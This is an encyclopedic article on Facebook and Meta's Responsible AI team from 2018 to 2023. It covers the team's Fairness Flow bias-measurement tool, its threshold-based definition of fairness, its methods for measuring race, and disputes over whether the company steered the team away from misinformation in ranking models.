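# Facebook and Meta's Responsible AI team, 2018 to 2023

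## How Facebook set up the team and what it was asked to do

The Responsible AI team (RAI) was a central group at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. It studied how the company's algorithms affect people and society and advised the engineers who built them. It began in April 2018 as the Society and AI Lab (SAIL), five people under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an engineer who had done more than almost anyone to spread machine learning through Facebook. In 2020 SAIL merged with a group working on data privacy and became Responsible AI. Meta dispersed the team in November 2023. Outsiders knew it mainly for Fairness Flow, a toolkit for comparing how well a model works for different groups of users, and for a dispute over which algorithms it did not work on. Karen Hao argued in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) that the company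 had steered the team away from its most harmful algorithms.

### What the algorithms do

A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions from patterns in past data, whereas a traditional program follows rules an engineer wrote. Hao gives the example of a model trained on records of ad clicks. It might learn that women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men do, and would then show more of those ads to women without any engineer having to write that rule or know about it.

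By 2018 Facebook had thousands of models running at once. Many were ranking models, which decide which posts, groups or ads a user sees and in what order. Quiñonero Candela explained the basic design in Weights & Biases' *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, a podcast interview from 2020. For each post, separate models estimate the probability that this particular user will click on it, comment on it or share it. Engineers give each of those actions a score, and the system combines scores and probabilities into one number. In its simplest form:

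value of a post = (click score × chance of a click) + (comment score × chance of a comment) + (share score × chance of a share)

The posts with the highest values go to the top. With invented scores of 1 for a click and 10 for a comment, a post with a 10 percent chance of a click and a 5 percent chance of a comment is worth 0.6. It ranks above a post with a 40 percent chance of a click and no chance of a comment, which is worth 0.4. People choose the scores, and the calculation doesn't account for whether a post is true unless somebody adds a term for it.

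By late 2020, the recommendation models used for ranking took up more than half of Facebook's AI training cycles, and the capacity for training them had quadrupled in 18 months, according to *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (2020).

A content-moderation model instead predicts whether a post breaks the platform's rules. Depending on the prediction, the system can remove the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. In *Facebook as an AI company* (2020), Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president of AI, told Matt Turck that the company had 30,000 moderators for billions of pieces of content a day. Software therefore did most of the finding and flagging. It also searched for near-copies of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misleading.

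Before any new model went live, engineers tested its effect on engagement, which included likes, comments, shares and a metric called L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, described the test to Hao. A team released the new model to a small subset of users and measured how their likes, comments and shares changed. If engagement fell too far, the team discarded the model. Otherwise, the team deployed it and kept monitoring engagement. Every few days, Gade's engineers got an alert that likes or comments were down, looked for the cause and decided whether a model needed retraining.

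Hao reports that moderation models went through the same test as ranking models. A model that accurately caught rule-breaking posts could therefore, in principle, fail because people enjoyed those posts. She doesn't say how large a drop in engagement would fail a model, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

### Why Facebook chose Quiñonero Candela

Quiñonero Candela was born in Spain, grew up in Morocco, and earned his PhD at the Technical University of Denmark. According to a biography from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Facebook co-founded, he also held research posts in Germany and taught machine learning at Cambridge. By early 2012 he was a manager at Microsoft Research in Britain, where his team used machine learning to get more people to click on ads in the Bing search engine. In March he visited a friend at Facebook's headquarters and watched an engineer working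 alone push a major update to the website, which would have taken a lot of paperwork at Microsoft. He signed a job offer from Facebook within a week.

Quiñonero Candela arrived in the middle of 2012. Facebook had just gone public, revenue was flat, and the ads team was under heavy pressure to predict clicks better. In its existing system, a large set of decision trees, retrained every few weeks, sorted each case into categories, and a simpler statistical model continually relearned how much weight to give each category. Quiñonero Candela thought the setup was "begging for a proper neural net", but he told Weights & Biases that he was more bothered that new ideas took six weeks to two months to reach users. He made speed the priority and set his engineers the goal of shipping new models every week. They automated what they could and made every experiment visible to colleagues, who could copy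 and change it. Hao writes that within a year the cycle had shrunk to one week.

The team that ranked the news feed began working with Quiñonero Candela in the summer of 2013. A model that can predict who will click on an ad can, with different training data, predict who will like or share a friend's post. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, then decided to invest heavily in AI and created two teams. They recruited the well-known researcher Yann LeCun in December 2013 to lead FAIR, a fundamental research lab. Three months later, Quiñonero Candela took charge of the second team, Applied Machine Learning (AML), which would put the technology into products.

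At AML he oversaw the building of FBLearner Flow, a platform that brought the same approach to the whole company. An engineer with little machine-learning experience could pick a ready-made training pipeline, search past experiments and launch a variation on one of them. Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow* (2016) dates the start of the work to late 2014. By May 2016 more than a quarter of the company's engineers were using the platform. They had trained over a million models on it, and the models in live use were making more than 6 million predictions per second. Fewer than 150 people had written the pipelines that everybody else ran. Quiñonero Candela illustrated the benefit with Instagram, whose feed had always run from newest to oldest. A team assigned to rank it could open the system that ranked Facebook's news feed and borrow whatever worked.

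He knew the company's recommendation systems as well as anyone, and for a couple of years he had sat a few steps from Zuckerberg's desk. He was an obvious pick if Facebook wanted someone its engineers would listen to, but he would also be examining the consequences of his own work.

### A vague assignment

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had harvested the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. The scandal added to existing concern that the platform's algorithms were amplifying fake news and hate speech. On March 23 Quiñonero Candela gave a long-scheduled talk on AI, ethics and privacy, and opened by telling the audience he would accept their criticism.

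Schroepfer then asked Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine the societal impact of the company's algorithms, a directive Hao calls "a little vague". The vagueness may have been part of the reason for creating a team. Schroepfer told Hao that when an area is important, urgent and poorly defined, Facebook creates a dedicated group with the right leader, and that product teams take on more of the work as the area matures. Quiñonero Candela had leeway to choose which questions about AI and society to work on.

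SAIL's five members came from different parts of the company. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of a tool for measuring algorithmic bias, which occurs when a system consistently treats groups of people differently or is more accurate for some groups than for others. The tool became Fairness Flow, and Kloumann presented it on May 2, 2018, at F8, Facebook's developer conference, when SAIL was about a month old. Quartz reported that the first test was on the algorithm that matched job seekers with employers, and that it compared the quality of recommendations for men and women and for people over and under 40. Facebook didn't say whether it had found any bias. SAIL had no earlier work to build on for its other subjects.

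The team's early discussions went well beyond checking models for unequal accuracy. A former leader in Facebook's AI organization, who sat in on some of the early meetings, told Hao about a proposal to reduce polarization. A model would identify comments that expressed extreme views, and the site would hide those comments by default but let users click to reveal them.

### The hub that was meant to stop projects

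The early meetings also covered how much power SAIL should have. According to Hao's reconstruction, the plan was to start by writing guidelines on what product teams should and shouldn't do with AI. The hope was that SAIL would eventually become the company's central hub for evaluating AI projects, with the power to stop those that broke the guidelines.

Three years later, this had not happened. Former employees, mostly speaking anonymously, told Hao that work which didn't help Facebook grow had trouble getting money or support, and that SAIL "languished" in its first months. More money and staff came after September 2018, when Zuckerberg made bias in moderation models the priority, but they did not amount to a veto.

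The evidence that the team had no veto is much firmer, because it comes from Facebook itself and from auditors it had let in. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, completed by the law firm Relman Colfax in July 2020, describes Fairness Flow and its guidelines as voluntary, unavailable to some teams, and so far applied only "a limited number of times". In December 2019, RAI also began piloting consultations, in which a product team that suspected a problem of fairness, bias or privacy could discuss it with a small core group of specialists. After the discussion, the product team chose whether to carry on alone or ask for more help. Product teams thus decided both whether to start a review and how to respond to it. The auditors "strongly" believed that such checks had to be mandatory and company-wide.

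In Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), Kloumann and a colleague wrote that Fairness Flow was still optional and that product teams ultimately decided how to measure fairness. They wrote that the company aimed to require comprehensive assessments over time.

Quiñonero Candela had a principled reason for keeping the team's role advisory. He told Weights & Biases that what counts as fair is partly a political question, which an AI engineer should raise but not settle. His team was therefore building a framework that offered "a big menu of questions" for product leaders, lawyers, ethicists and outside experts to work through. This is a reasonable argument against letting RAI dictate the answers, but it does little to explain why a product team could decline to ask the questions.

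### The merger of 2020, and three founding dates

In 2020 SAIL merged with a team working on data privacy to become Responsible AI. Quiñonero Candela became its Distinguished Technical Lead. According to a speaker biography in the MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* series, he led technical strategy for fairness and inclusiveness, robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Rachad Alao was the engineering director, and Facebook's *Teaching fairness to machines* (2021) credits him and his team with advances in machine learning that protects users' privacy.

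Because of the merger, sources disagree about when the team began. Those that say 2018 count from the founding of SAIL, often using the later name, and those that say 2020 count from the merger. VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* (2021), for example, says the Responsible AI team developed Fairness Flow in 2018, two years before a team of that name existed. Some sources give 2019, which is harder to explain because neither group was founded that year. The most likely explanation is that Alao, whom Hao introduces as engineering director of Responsible AI, joined the company in April 2019.

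### Where the team sat

RAI belonged to Facebook's central AI organization, which Pesenti ran. He reported to Schroepfer, who reported to Zuckerberg. Pesenti told Turck that more of Facebook's machine-learning engineers worked in the product teams than in his own organization. RAI had no line authority over those engineers, so it had to persuade them.

RAI's staff were an unusual mix for an engineering department. Relman Colfax lists ethicists, social and political scientists, policy experts, AI researchers and engineers, and notes that Facebook had also hired people from civil society groups close to the civil rights movement. Researchers at FAIR, in the same organization, worked to advance the science of AI in general and published their results, while RAI's specialists worked on the models Facebook already used.

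The company also kept RAI apart from its integrity teams, which worked against misinformation, hate speech, polarization and similar harms. In a post on its principles for responsible AI, Facebook (2021) described RAI as a counterpart to the Privacy team, which led its data privacy efforts, and to the Integrity teams, which enforced the platform's policies. A separate Responsible Innovation team helped product teams think through the risks of new products. Under this division, the integrity teams and the applied engineers who worked with them were responsible for catching hate speech. RAI could help them check whether their model made more mistakes on one group's posts than on another's.

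## How Fairness Flow measures bias in models and human labels

RAI's instrument for that check was Fairness Flow, a library of Python code that engineers ran on a sample of a model's decisions. In its March 2021 description of the tool, Facebook listed what an engineer had to supply:

- the model's predictions
- the labels, which record the right answer for each case
- each person's group, such as gender or an age band
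- sampling weights, which correct for how the engineer picked the cases (if violating posts are far more common in the sample than on the site, the weights restore the true proportions)

The engineer also stated the type of model and chose the measurements.

Fairness Flow then split the data by group and calculated the model's performance on each. It counted the examples in each group, because a model may do badly on a group it has rarely seen. It also measured how accurately the model classified or ranked content, and whether the model over- or underpredicted. A model overpredicts for a group if, for example, it gives the group's posts an average 30 percent chance of breaking the rules when only 20 percent of them do. The engineer received a report with the metrics, their statistical confidence and a written guide to interpreting them. The tool could also save the results to a database for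 continuous monitoring.

In the first public test, on the jobs algorithm in May 2018, the team also examined how diverse the algorithm's training data was. Facebook said it had developed the tool with outside organizations, including the Brookings Institution. Brookings told Quartz it had invited Facebook to roundtables on algorithmic bias but had not worked on the tool.

A gap between groups doesn't prove bias, since groups can behave differently. Engineers needed a rule for deciding which gaps mattered. According to Hao, Fairness Flow offered four definitions of fairness. A speech-recognition model, for instance, might have to recognize all accents equally well, or meet a minimum accuracy for each one. Guidelines explained which definition suited which case, but nobody enforced them.

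### Product, policy and implementation

The team explained its preferred definition in March 2021. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, separate three levels at which a system can be unfair. The paper has 16 authors, among them Quiñonero Candela and Kloumann. Their main example is a system that removes bullying:

- Product: should the platform remove bullying automatically at all, and whose interests should come first?
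- Policy: what counts as bullying, and do some groups need special protection?
- Implementation: do the models and the human labelers apply the policy equally well to everyone's posts?

The levels also determine who has to act. Engineers can repair a faulty model and policy staff can rewrite a narrow rule, but if a product's goals are unfair, its leaders may have to rethink it and move a lot of resources. The paper's mathematics covers only implementation. A system could pass every test and still be unfair because of its rules or its purpose, and the paper advises practitioners to examine those if concerns remain after the system passes.

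### The implied threshold

A moderation system can wrongly flag a harmless post (a false positive) or miss a violating one (a false negative). Making it stricter reduces the misses and increases the wrong flags. The first step in the team's method is to ask how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Suppose a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs c. If a post has a probability p of breaking the rules, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of c × p. Acting is cheaper when

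1 − p < c × p, which means p > 1/(1 + c)

A system's implied threshold is the probability at which it actually starts to act. The formula doesn't depend on how common violations are in a group, so the best threshold is the same for groups with many or few violations, provided each type of mistake is equally harmful in both.

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who must decide which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients by risk but can't tell which of them have cancer. An untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, so c = 4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent. The hypothetical patients are:

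| Chance of cancer | Women (of whom have cancer) | Men (of whom have cancer) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Don't treat |
| About 16% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Don't treat |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

The doctor applies the same 20 percent threshold to both sexes. Two of the nine women with cancer go untreated, a false negative rate of 22 percent. Three of the seven men with cancer go untreated, a rate of 43 percent. The rates differ because a larger share of the men's cancers are in the low-risk categories.

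Equalizing the false negative rates to be fairer to men would increase the total harm to either women or men. The doctor could stop treating the women in the 25 percent category, which would raise the women's false negative rate to 44 percent. Six women would avoid unnecessary chemotherapy, but two more cancers would go untreated, and the total harm to women would rise from 19 to 21 with no benefit to men. Treating the men in the 16 percent category instead would cut their false negative rate to 14 percent but raise the total harm to men from 18 to 20.

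### Why the team preferred equal thresholds

In the cancer example, both kinds of mistake harm the patient. On a social network, a wrongful removal mainly harms the person who posted, while a missed violation harms the people who see it. The platform has to decide how to weigh these harms. If it considers wrongly filtering a message ten times as bad as letting spam through, c is 0.1 and the system should act only when it is at least 91 percent sure.

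The paper's rule is that if a mistake is equally harmful whichever group it affects, the system should apply the same implied threshold to every group. One of the paper's reasons for not equalizing error rates in moderation is that equal rates usually require a more lenient threshold for a group that posts more bullying, as if bullying mattered less when its members did it.

A group's error rates also depend on how many of its posts are easy to classify. A hypothetical group that has 10 of its 1,000 harmless posts removed has a false positive rate of 1 percent. If its members then post 1,000 birthday greetings and none are removed, the rate halves, though the system treats their borderline posts as before. A group could exploit this by flooding the site with obvious harassment, which the system would easily catch, lowering the group's false negative rate. A system built to equalize those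 rates would then have to become more lenient toward the group's other posts.

RAI applied similar reasoning to politics. According to Hao, Fairness Flow's documentation said that if conservatives posted more misinformation, a misinformation model should flag a larger share of their posts, and likewise for liberals. Hao also reported that members of the company's policy team took fairness to mean the opposite.

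The paper allows unequal thresholds when the costs differ. If the cancer were deadlier in women, c would be higher for women and the doctor should treat them at a lower risk, even though this would widen the gap in false negative rates. A platform might also decide to give female publishers extra protection from wrongful removal. The paper recommends that the people responsible for the product or policy make such choices openly.

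Nobody ever chose a value of c for many existing systems, but engineers can calculate the implied value from the threshold p, using c = (1 − p)/p. A doctor who treats women once their risk of cancer reaches 25 percent, and men once it reaches 16 percent, is acting as though a missed cancer were three times as bad as unnecessary treatment for women and about five times as bad for men. If nobody intended that difference, the doctor may be overestimating men's risk.

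### Finding the threshold of a live model

A moderation model gives each post a score, and the system acts on posts above a chosen cutoff. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80 percent chance of a violation. The implied threshold is the share of posts exactly at the cutoff that break the rules, which is hard to measure because almost no posts have exactly that score. Averaging the violation rate across a window around the cutoff gives too low a figure, because violations are rare and most posts in the window are near its lower end.

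The team instead fits a straight line to the posts near the cutoff, with scores on one axis and labels on the other (1 for a violation, 0 for none). A post at distance x from the cutoff gets the weight (1 − (x/d)³)³, where d is the distance at which the weight reaches zero, so the closest posts count most. The line's height at the cutoff is the estimate, which the team calls the prevalence at the threshold. If the estimate were 80 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B (invented figures), the system would be removing group B's posts on weaker evidence, despite using the same cutoff for both groups.

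### Testing the people who label posts

These measurements assume that the labels are right. People produce many of them, and a model trained on biased labels learns the bias. To test the labelers, Fairness Flow compares their decisions with expert labels for the same posts. Labelers answer only yes or no, so they provide no scores from which to find a cutoff.

The team borrowed Signal Detection Theory, which psychologists have used since the 1940s and 1950s to study decisions such as reading radar signals. In the theory, a labeler forms an impression of how strongly a post breaks the rules, and flags the post if that impression is stronger than a personal threshold, t. The impressions from harmless posts form a bell curve centered on zero, and those from violating posts form a bell curve of the same width centered on d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). A large d′ means the labeler can easily tell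 the two kinds of post apart.

The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are enough to calculate both numbers. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard bell curve into the point below which that share lies, and φ is the fraction of posts that break the rules:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′))

Here is an invented example in which 10 percent of each group's posts break the rules:

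| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 10% |
| Labelers' threshold, t | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| Separation, d′ | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| Implied threshold | 23% | 10% |
| Implied cost ratio, c | 3.3 | 9 |

The error rates alone are hard to interpret, since labelers wrongly flag more of group B's posts but miss more of group A's violations. The implied thresholds show that labelers are stricter with group B. They flag a post from group B once it has a 10 percent chance of breaking the rules, but a post from group A only at 23 percent. The two values of d′ are almost the same, so the difference isn't because one group's posts are harder to label.

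The paper acknowledges that this model of the mind is simple. If many posts are truly ambiguous, two bell curves fit badly and the estimate will be wrong. A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that a group's posts are hard to judge or that labelers are rushing through them.

### What the method can't do

The test of labelers uses experts' labels as the source of truth, though Facebook admitted that those labels could also be biased.

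The measurements in the paper also apply only to yes-or-no decisions, and Bakalar and colleagues write that best practices "do not yet exist" for more complex systems. This gap is serious at Facebook because ranking models use so much of its computing. Fairness Flow could compare ranking accuracy across groups, but the company warned that the right metric for bullying might not suit the news feed. Models also feed into one another, so models that each pass a fairness check may still produce an unfair result together.

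Fairness Flow doesn't repair the bias it finds. Other researchers have built fairness requirements into a model's training, but the paper argues that this is often unwise, because it makes the model less accurate and can hide the cause of the problem, such as too little data or a badly chosen target. It recommends that engineers investigate each case. That seems sensible, but it leaves the repair to product teams that didn't have to run the test at all.

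### Measuring race without knowing it

Each of these comparisons requires knowing who belongs to which group. The paper acknowledges that conflicts between privacy and fairness had sometimes left its authors without the data to study certain groups. It says that internet platforms may ask for age and gender but "rarely collect or infer" a user's race. This is hard to reconcile with Hao's reporting that every Facebook profile carried some 200 traits, including race, that users had supplied or models had estimated. Perhaps the company thought such estimates too unreliable or too sensitive for fairness tests, but neither source confirms this.

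Some researchers at the company had tried to compare races using estimates. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* reports that employees told NBC News they had studied Instagram's automated system for disabling accounts in 2019. Users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50 percent more likely to lose their accounts than users who seemed to be white. The employees said managers told them to stop the research. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users Much More* reports that the company called the method flawed. By RAI's later reasoning, a gap in removal rates isn't enough to tell whether the system applied a stricter standard to Black users. The researchers would have needed the implied threshold for each race, and therefore usable data on race.

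In November 2021, three and a half years after the tool's first test, the company was still working out how to get such data. Roy Austin, Meta's deputy general counsel for civil rights, wrote, "We can't address what we can't measure," and announced two methods in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021). *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) gave the technical details.

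One method estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. It combines census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname and of people in a given area to calculate the probability that a user belongs to each race. Analysts then add up these probabilities over many users. Bakalar and colleagues had warned that inferring sensitive traits could multiply the errors in group assignment "by orders of magnitude".

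The other method was a voluntary survey of Instagram users in the United States, which RAI helped design so that Meta would never see anyone's answer. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) explains the steps:

1. The polling company YouGov records each answer under a random number. Meta knows which account has which number, but not the answer.
2. YouGov splits each answer into pieces that reveal it only when someone adds them all together. An answer coded as 1 might become 58, −12 and −45. Each of several universities gets one piece.
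3. Meta sends the universities encrypted results from the model under test, listed by random number.
4. The universities jointly calculate a total for each racial group, add a little random noise and return it. Meta can decrypt only the total.

In January 2023 Meta (2023) reported that it had launched the survey and, as part of its work on housing discrimination, was using the surname method to measure who saw ads. It gave no results by race from either method.

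### What outside experts said

Facebook described Fairness Flow publicly on March 31, 2021. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London told VentureBeat that the description gave very little information about what the tool did. The paper, published three weeks earlier, includes most of the missing information.

Cook also argued that the tool only confirmed that "the garbage you've gotten out is consistent with the garbage you've put in". The test of labelers partly answers this, because it can reveal bias in the labels before a model learns from them. It doesn't help when the labels accurately record an unequal world. Cook gave the example of a system that shows technology jobs mainly to men because men click on them more. This system would pass, since its predictions could be equally accurate for men and women, so Cook's objection to the tool stands. The paper would treat this as a problem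 with the product's goals, but it leaves for future work how a company should organize its handling of such problems.

Os Keyes of the University of Washington objected that the tool measured accuracy against a single version of the truth, when labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might judge a post differently. The paper treats the decision of an expert in the written policy as the truth, which doesn't settle whether the policy suits Kosovo. The paper also doesn't say who the experts are or where they come from, which Keyes had asked. Keyes doubted that the system could handle people who belong to several groups at once. The system described in the paper does let engineers compare intersections of groups, although results for small groups will be less certain.

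Keyes's harshest remark was that Facebook didn't "even make everyone do the thing". Nothing in the paper answers that.

### How much Facebook used it

As of September 2018, Facebook had measured almost none of its models for bias, according to Hao. Testing was still optional in March 2021, when Facebook (2021) announced the paper. In the announcement, the company said RAI had used these and other methods on "an initial set" of systems, but didn't say how many.

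A few uses of Fairness Flow are public. During India's 2019 general election, Facebook used a model to pick out political content for human reviewers to check for interference. Relman Colfax report that Facebook used Fairness Flow to check the model's accuracy across India's languages and regions. If the model had underestimated the risk in one language, fewer reviewers would have looked at posts in that language. The auditors also describe a clearer improvement in the camera of Facebook's Portal video-calling device, which had followed people of some genders and skin tones less well. Engineers built more representative test data and improved the camera, but the auditors credit RAI's guidelines and don't mention Fairness Flow. They say they couldn't judge how effective the team's pilots were, partly because they didn't have full access to the details.

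Instagram used Fairness Flow most extensively. A separate Equity team there introduced model cards, questionnaires that engineers fill in before launching a model, which included a bias assessment using the tool. Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth (2021) write in *Equity updates* that teams used the cards before the 2020 US election to check that temporary measures against misinformation and violent content didn't unfairly affect any community. By spring 2021 the cards were in use across Instagram's integrity systems, and the company planned to have one for every Instagram model by the end of 2022. It had also started using Fairness Flow to look for errors in its ads system. None of these accounts gives the number of models tested or error rates before and after a fix.

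In June 2021 Facebook said it aimed to eventually extend similar measurements to all its AI products, and that product teams in its AI organization were starting to adopt fairness goals. That November, 16 months after the auditors had called for mandatory checks, Meta (2021) was still evaluating whether it could require them. In its January 2023 review of its AI fairness work, Meta didn't mention Fairness Flow or say whether Instagram had met its target for model cards.

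## Why the team did not work on misinformation: Karen Hao's account and the replies

Fairness Flow could show whether a misinformation model was stricter with one group than with another, but not how much misinformation the ranking models were spreading. Rumman Chowdhury, whose startup Parity advised companies on responsible AI, read RAI's documentation for Hao and found it surprising that the team would discuss fairness and "not talk about the very real issues happening today". In her article of March 11, 2021, Hao tries to explain why the team did not work on misinformation.

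### How Hao reported the story

In the spring of 2020 Ari Entin, Facebook's AI communications director, emailed Hao to offer a deeper look at the company's AI work. She spoke to several AI leaders, chose Quiñonero Candela as the subject of her story and interviewed him regularly by video, with Entin on the call. She writes that she kept asking about misinformation and hate speech, and that the two men only wanted to talk about bias. She also interviewed Schroepfer, Alao, outside experts, and current and former employees. Many of her sources asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. Facebook didn't let her interview Zuckerberg.

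The company seems to have expected a friendlier article. Hao tweeted that Facebook had given her an early draft of its fairness paper and timed the paper's publication to match her story (quoted in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant*, 2021). LeCun responded on Twitter that her piece was full of "factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". In the tweets quoted there, he mostly defends Facebook's record in Myanmar and disputes its role in polarization. He doesn't identify an error in her account of RAI.

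### The case against engagement

Hao's argument starts with the ranking models, which she says favored posts that outraged people because engineers trained them to maximize engagement. She cites a 2016 internal presentation, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, in which the Facebook researcher Monica Lee wrote that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. She also cites a chart Zuckerberg published in November 2018, in which engagement rose as posts came closer to breaking the rules. Her evidence on polarization is thinner. A former AI researcher, whom she doesn't name, said his team had confirmed in "study after study" that models that maximize engagement increase polarization, but she doesn't cite the studies.

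Hao next claims that Facebook shelved remedies that reduced engagement. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force on polarization. It found that polarization correlated with engagement and proposed changes such as recommending a wider range of groups. Its members acknowledged that some of their ideas were "antigrowth". Most of the proposals did not go ahead, and the task force disbanded. This part of Hao's account also relies on documents the Journal had reviewed.

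The anonymous researcher also told Hao that his team had found that users who posted or engaged with melancholy content could easily spiral into increasingly negative material. The team proposed showing them less of it, but he said leaders hesitated. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal. Leaders strongly supported a different project, a model for spotting people about to livestream their suicide, which required no changes to ranking and hardly affected engagement. The researcher dismissed it as "more of a PR stunt". Facebook disputed this and said the project had led to more wellness checks, but it published no accuracy figures.

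In his November 2018 note, Zuckerberg proposed building better moderation models to detect posts close to the line and push them down the feed. Hao objects that a model needs thousands or even millions of examples before it can recognize a new kind of falsehood, and that the ranking models promote whatever it misses in the meantime. LeCun responded on Twitter that over the previous two years Facebook had built multilingual systems that could detect hate speech in any language without much training data. He also conceded that the company hadn't acted quickly enough in Myanmar to prevent "some bad things". As recently as August 2019, employees estimated that Facebook acted on about 2 percent of the hate speech on the platform, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*.

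### The meeting of September 20, 2018

On August 29, 2018, with midterm elections approaching, Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that Facebook, Twitter and Google were biased against conservatives. A Trump tweet spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's founding. He wanted to know what Quiñonero Candela had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from content-moderation models. By the end of the meeting, Hao writes, bias was the team's top priority.

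Hao doesn't say who described the meeting to her. Alao confirmed on the record that leaders had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work, but he joined seven months after the meeting, so he can only have seen the later pressure.

Hao's explanation of the motive is partly inference. She argues that Zuckerberg wanted to protect growth, which angry conservative users and a hostile Republican government threatened. She adds that Schroepfer expected Congress to regulate algorithmic discrimination soon. The timing fits her explanation. Facebook denied it, and a spokesperson told her, "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do." That reason explains why Facebook founded a team in April but not why bias overtook everything else in September.

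However, Zuckerberg didn't impose the subject on an unwilling team, since SAIL already had Kloumann's bias tool and Quiñonero Candela had been reading about algorithmic fairness. There is also little sign that SAIL had a misinformation project to abandon. The closest example in Hao's account is the early proposal to hide extreme comments. The best-supported conclusion is that Zuckerberg narrowed a broad, poorly funded assignment to the part most useful to him and funded that part.

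### Two meanings of fairness

The Republican accusations also led to a disagreement about what fairness meant. Joel Kaplan, the vice president of global public policy, was Facebook's highest-ranking Republican. After conservatives began complaining of bias in 2016, his staff started reviewing misinformation models by hand. A former researcher whose work went through these reviews told Hao that the policy staff assembled groups of users who engaged with conservative pages and content, then checked how a model's decisions would affect those users' posts.

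RAI's later guidance followed its preference for equal implied thresholds and let a model flag more posts from whichever side posted more misinformation. Members of Kaplan's team held that a model shouldn't affect conservatives more than liberals.

Suppose two political sides each publish 1,000 posts about vaccines. A model catches 80 percent of each side's false posts and never flags a true one:

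| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 20 |
| Posts flagged under RAI's guidance | 80 | 16 |
| Posts flagged if side A may lose no more than side B | 16 | 16 |
| False posts that then stay up | 84 | 4 |

Requiring the model to flag the same number of posts from each side cuts the number of false posts caught from 96 to 32. The engineers could instead match the numbers by flagging 64 more of side B's posts, but at most four of those would be false. If side B posted no misinformation, a model that was not allowed to affect side A more than side B would be unable to flag anything.

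According to the former researcher, Kaplan's team stopped a model that detected false medical claims and was clearly shrinking the audience for anti-vaccine campaigns. The team said the model could not launch until the researchers removed the disparity. "There's no point, then," the researcher told Hao. This anonymous researcher is her only source for the incident. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. The spokesperson denied any pattern of such interference and said the cases in earlier press reports were individual instances that reporters had mischaracterized.

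The magazine later corrected a line that wrongly suggested Kaplan had used Fairness Flow, but it kept the claim that members of his team had asked for retraining in ways that contradicted RAI's guidelines. Hao notes that many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the policy staff weren't necessarily defying guidance that existed at the time.

The policy team's position has a reasonable worry behind it. If the people labeling posts as false are biased against conservatives, a model trained on their labels will flag too many conservative posts and still look accurate. But unequal impact alone doesn't show that the labels are biased, because the groups may behave differently. Cameron and colleagues describe a 2022 preprint in which researchers at MIT and Yale found that Twitter had suspended Republicans much more often than Democrats. The Republicans had also posted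 substantially more misinformation, so a neutral policy could have produced the gap. Testing the labels for bias, as RAI proposed, addresses the worry without protecting false posts.

Internal documents strongly suggest that political concerns regularly influenced Facebook's decisions about what users saw. In late 2020 a departing employee wrote a memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, complaining that public policy staff routinely reviewed major changes to ranking and often blocked those that could hurt powerful politicians. The memo cites a July 2020 veto of changes to group recommendations, over fears that political figures would accuse Facebook of bias. Some colleagues agreed with the memo, while another replied that Facebook was already removing too much speech. Cameron and colleagues found a 2019 post with a similar account of a dropped plan to favor news sources that users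 rated as trustworthy. Facebook had said it never withheld a news feed change because of its effect on one party. These are employees' explanations of senior executives' decisions, and the executives may have had other reasons too.

Even RAI's version of fairness did not address what Facebook recommended. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies, asked Hao whether recommending an extremist group would be fair as long as everyone got the recommendation.

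### Whose job was it to change the ranking?

Hao asked Quiñonero Candela why his team hadn't looked at changing the ranking models to limit misinformation and extremism. He said this was other teams' job and that it was "not feasible" for RAI to study everything. A spokesperson told her Facebook spread the work across teams with expertise in each part of the platform, because giving it to one team was "not how the company operates". That is hard to reconcile with Schroepfer's reason for creating a central RAI, since misinformation was surely also an important, urgent and poorly defined problem.

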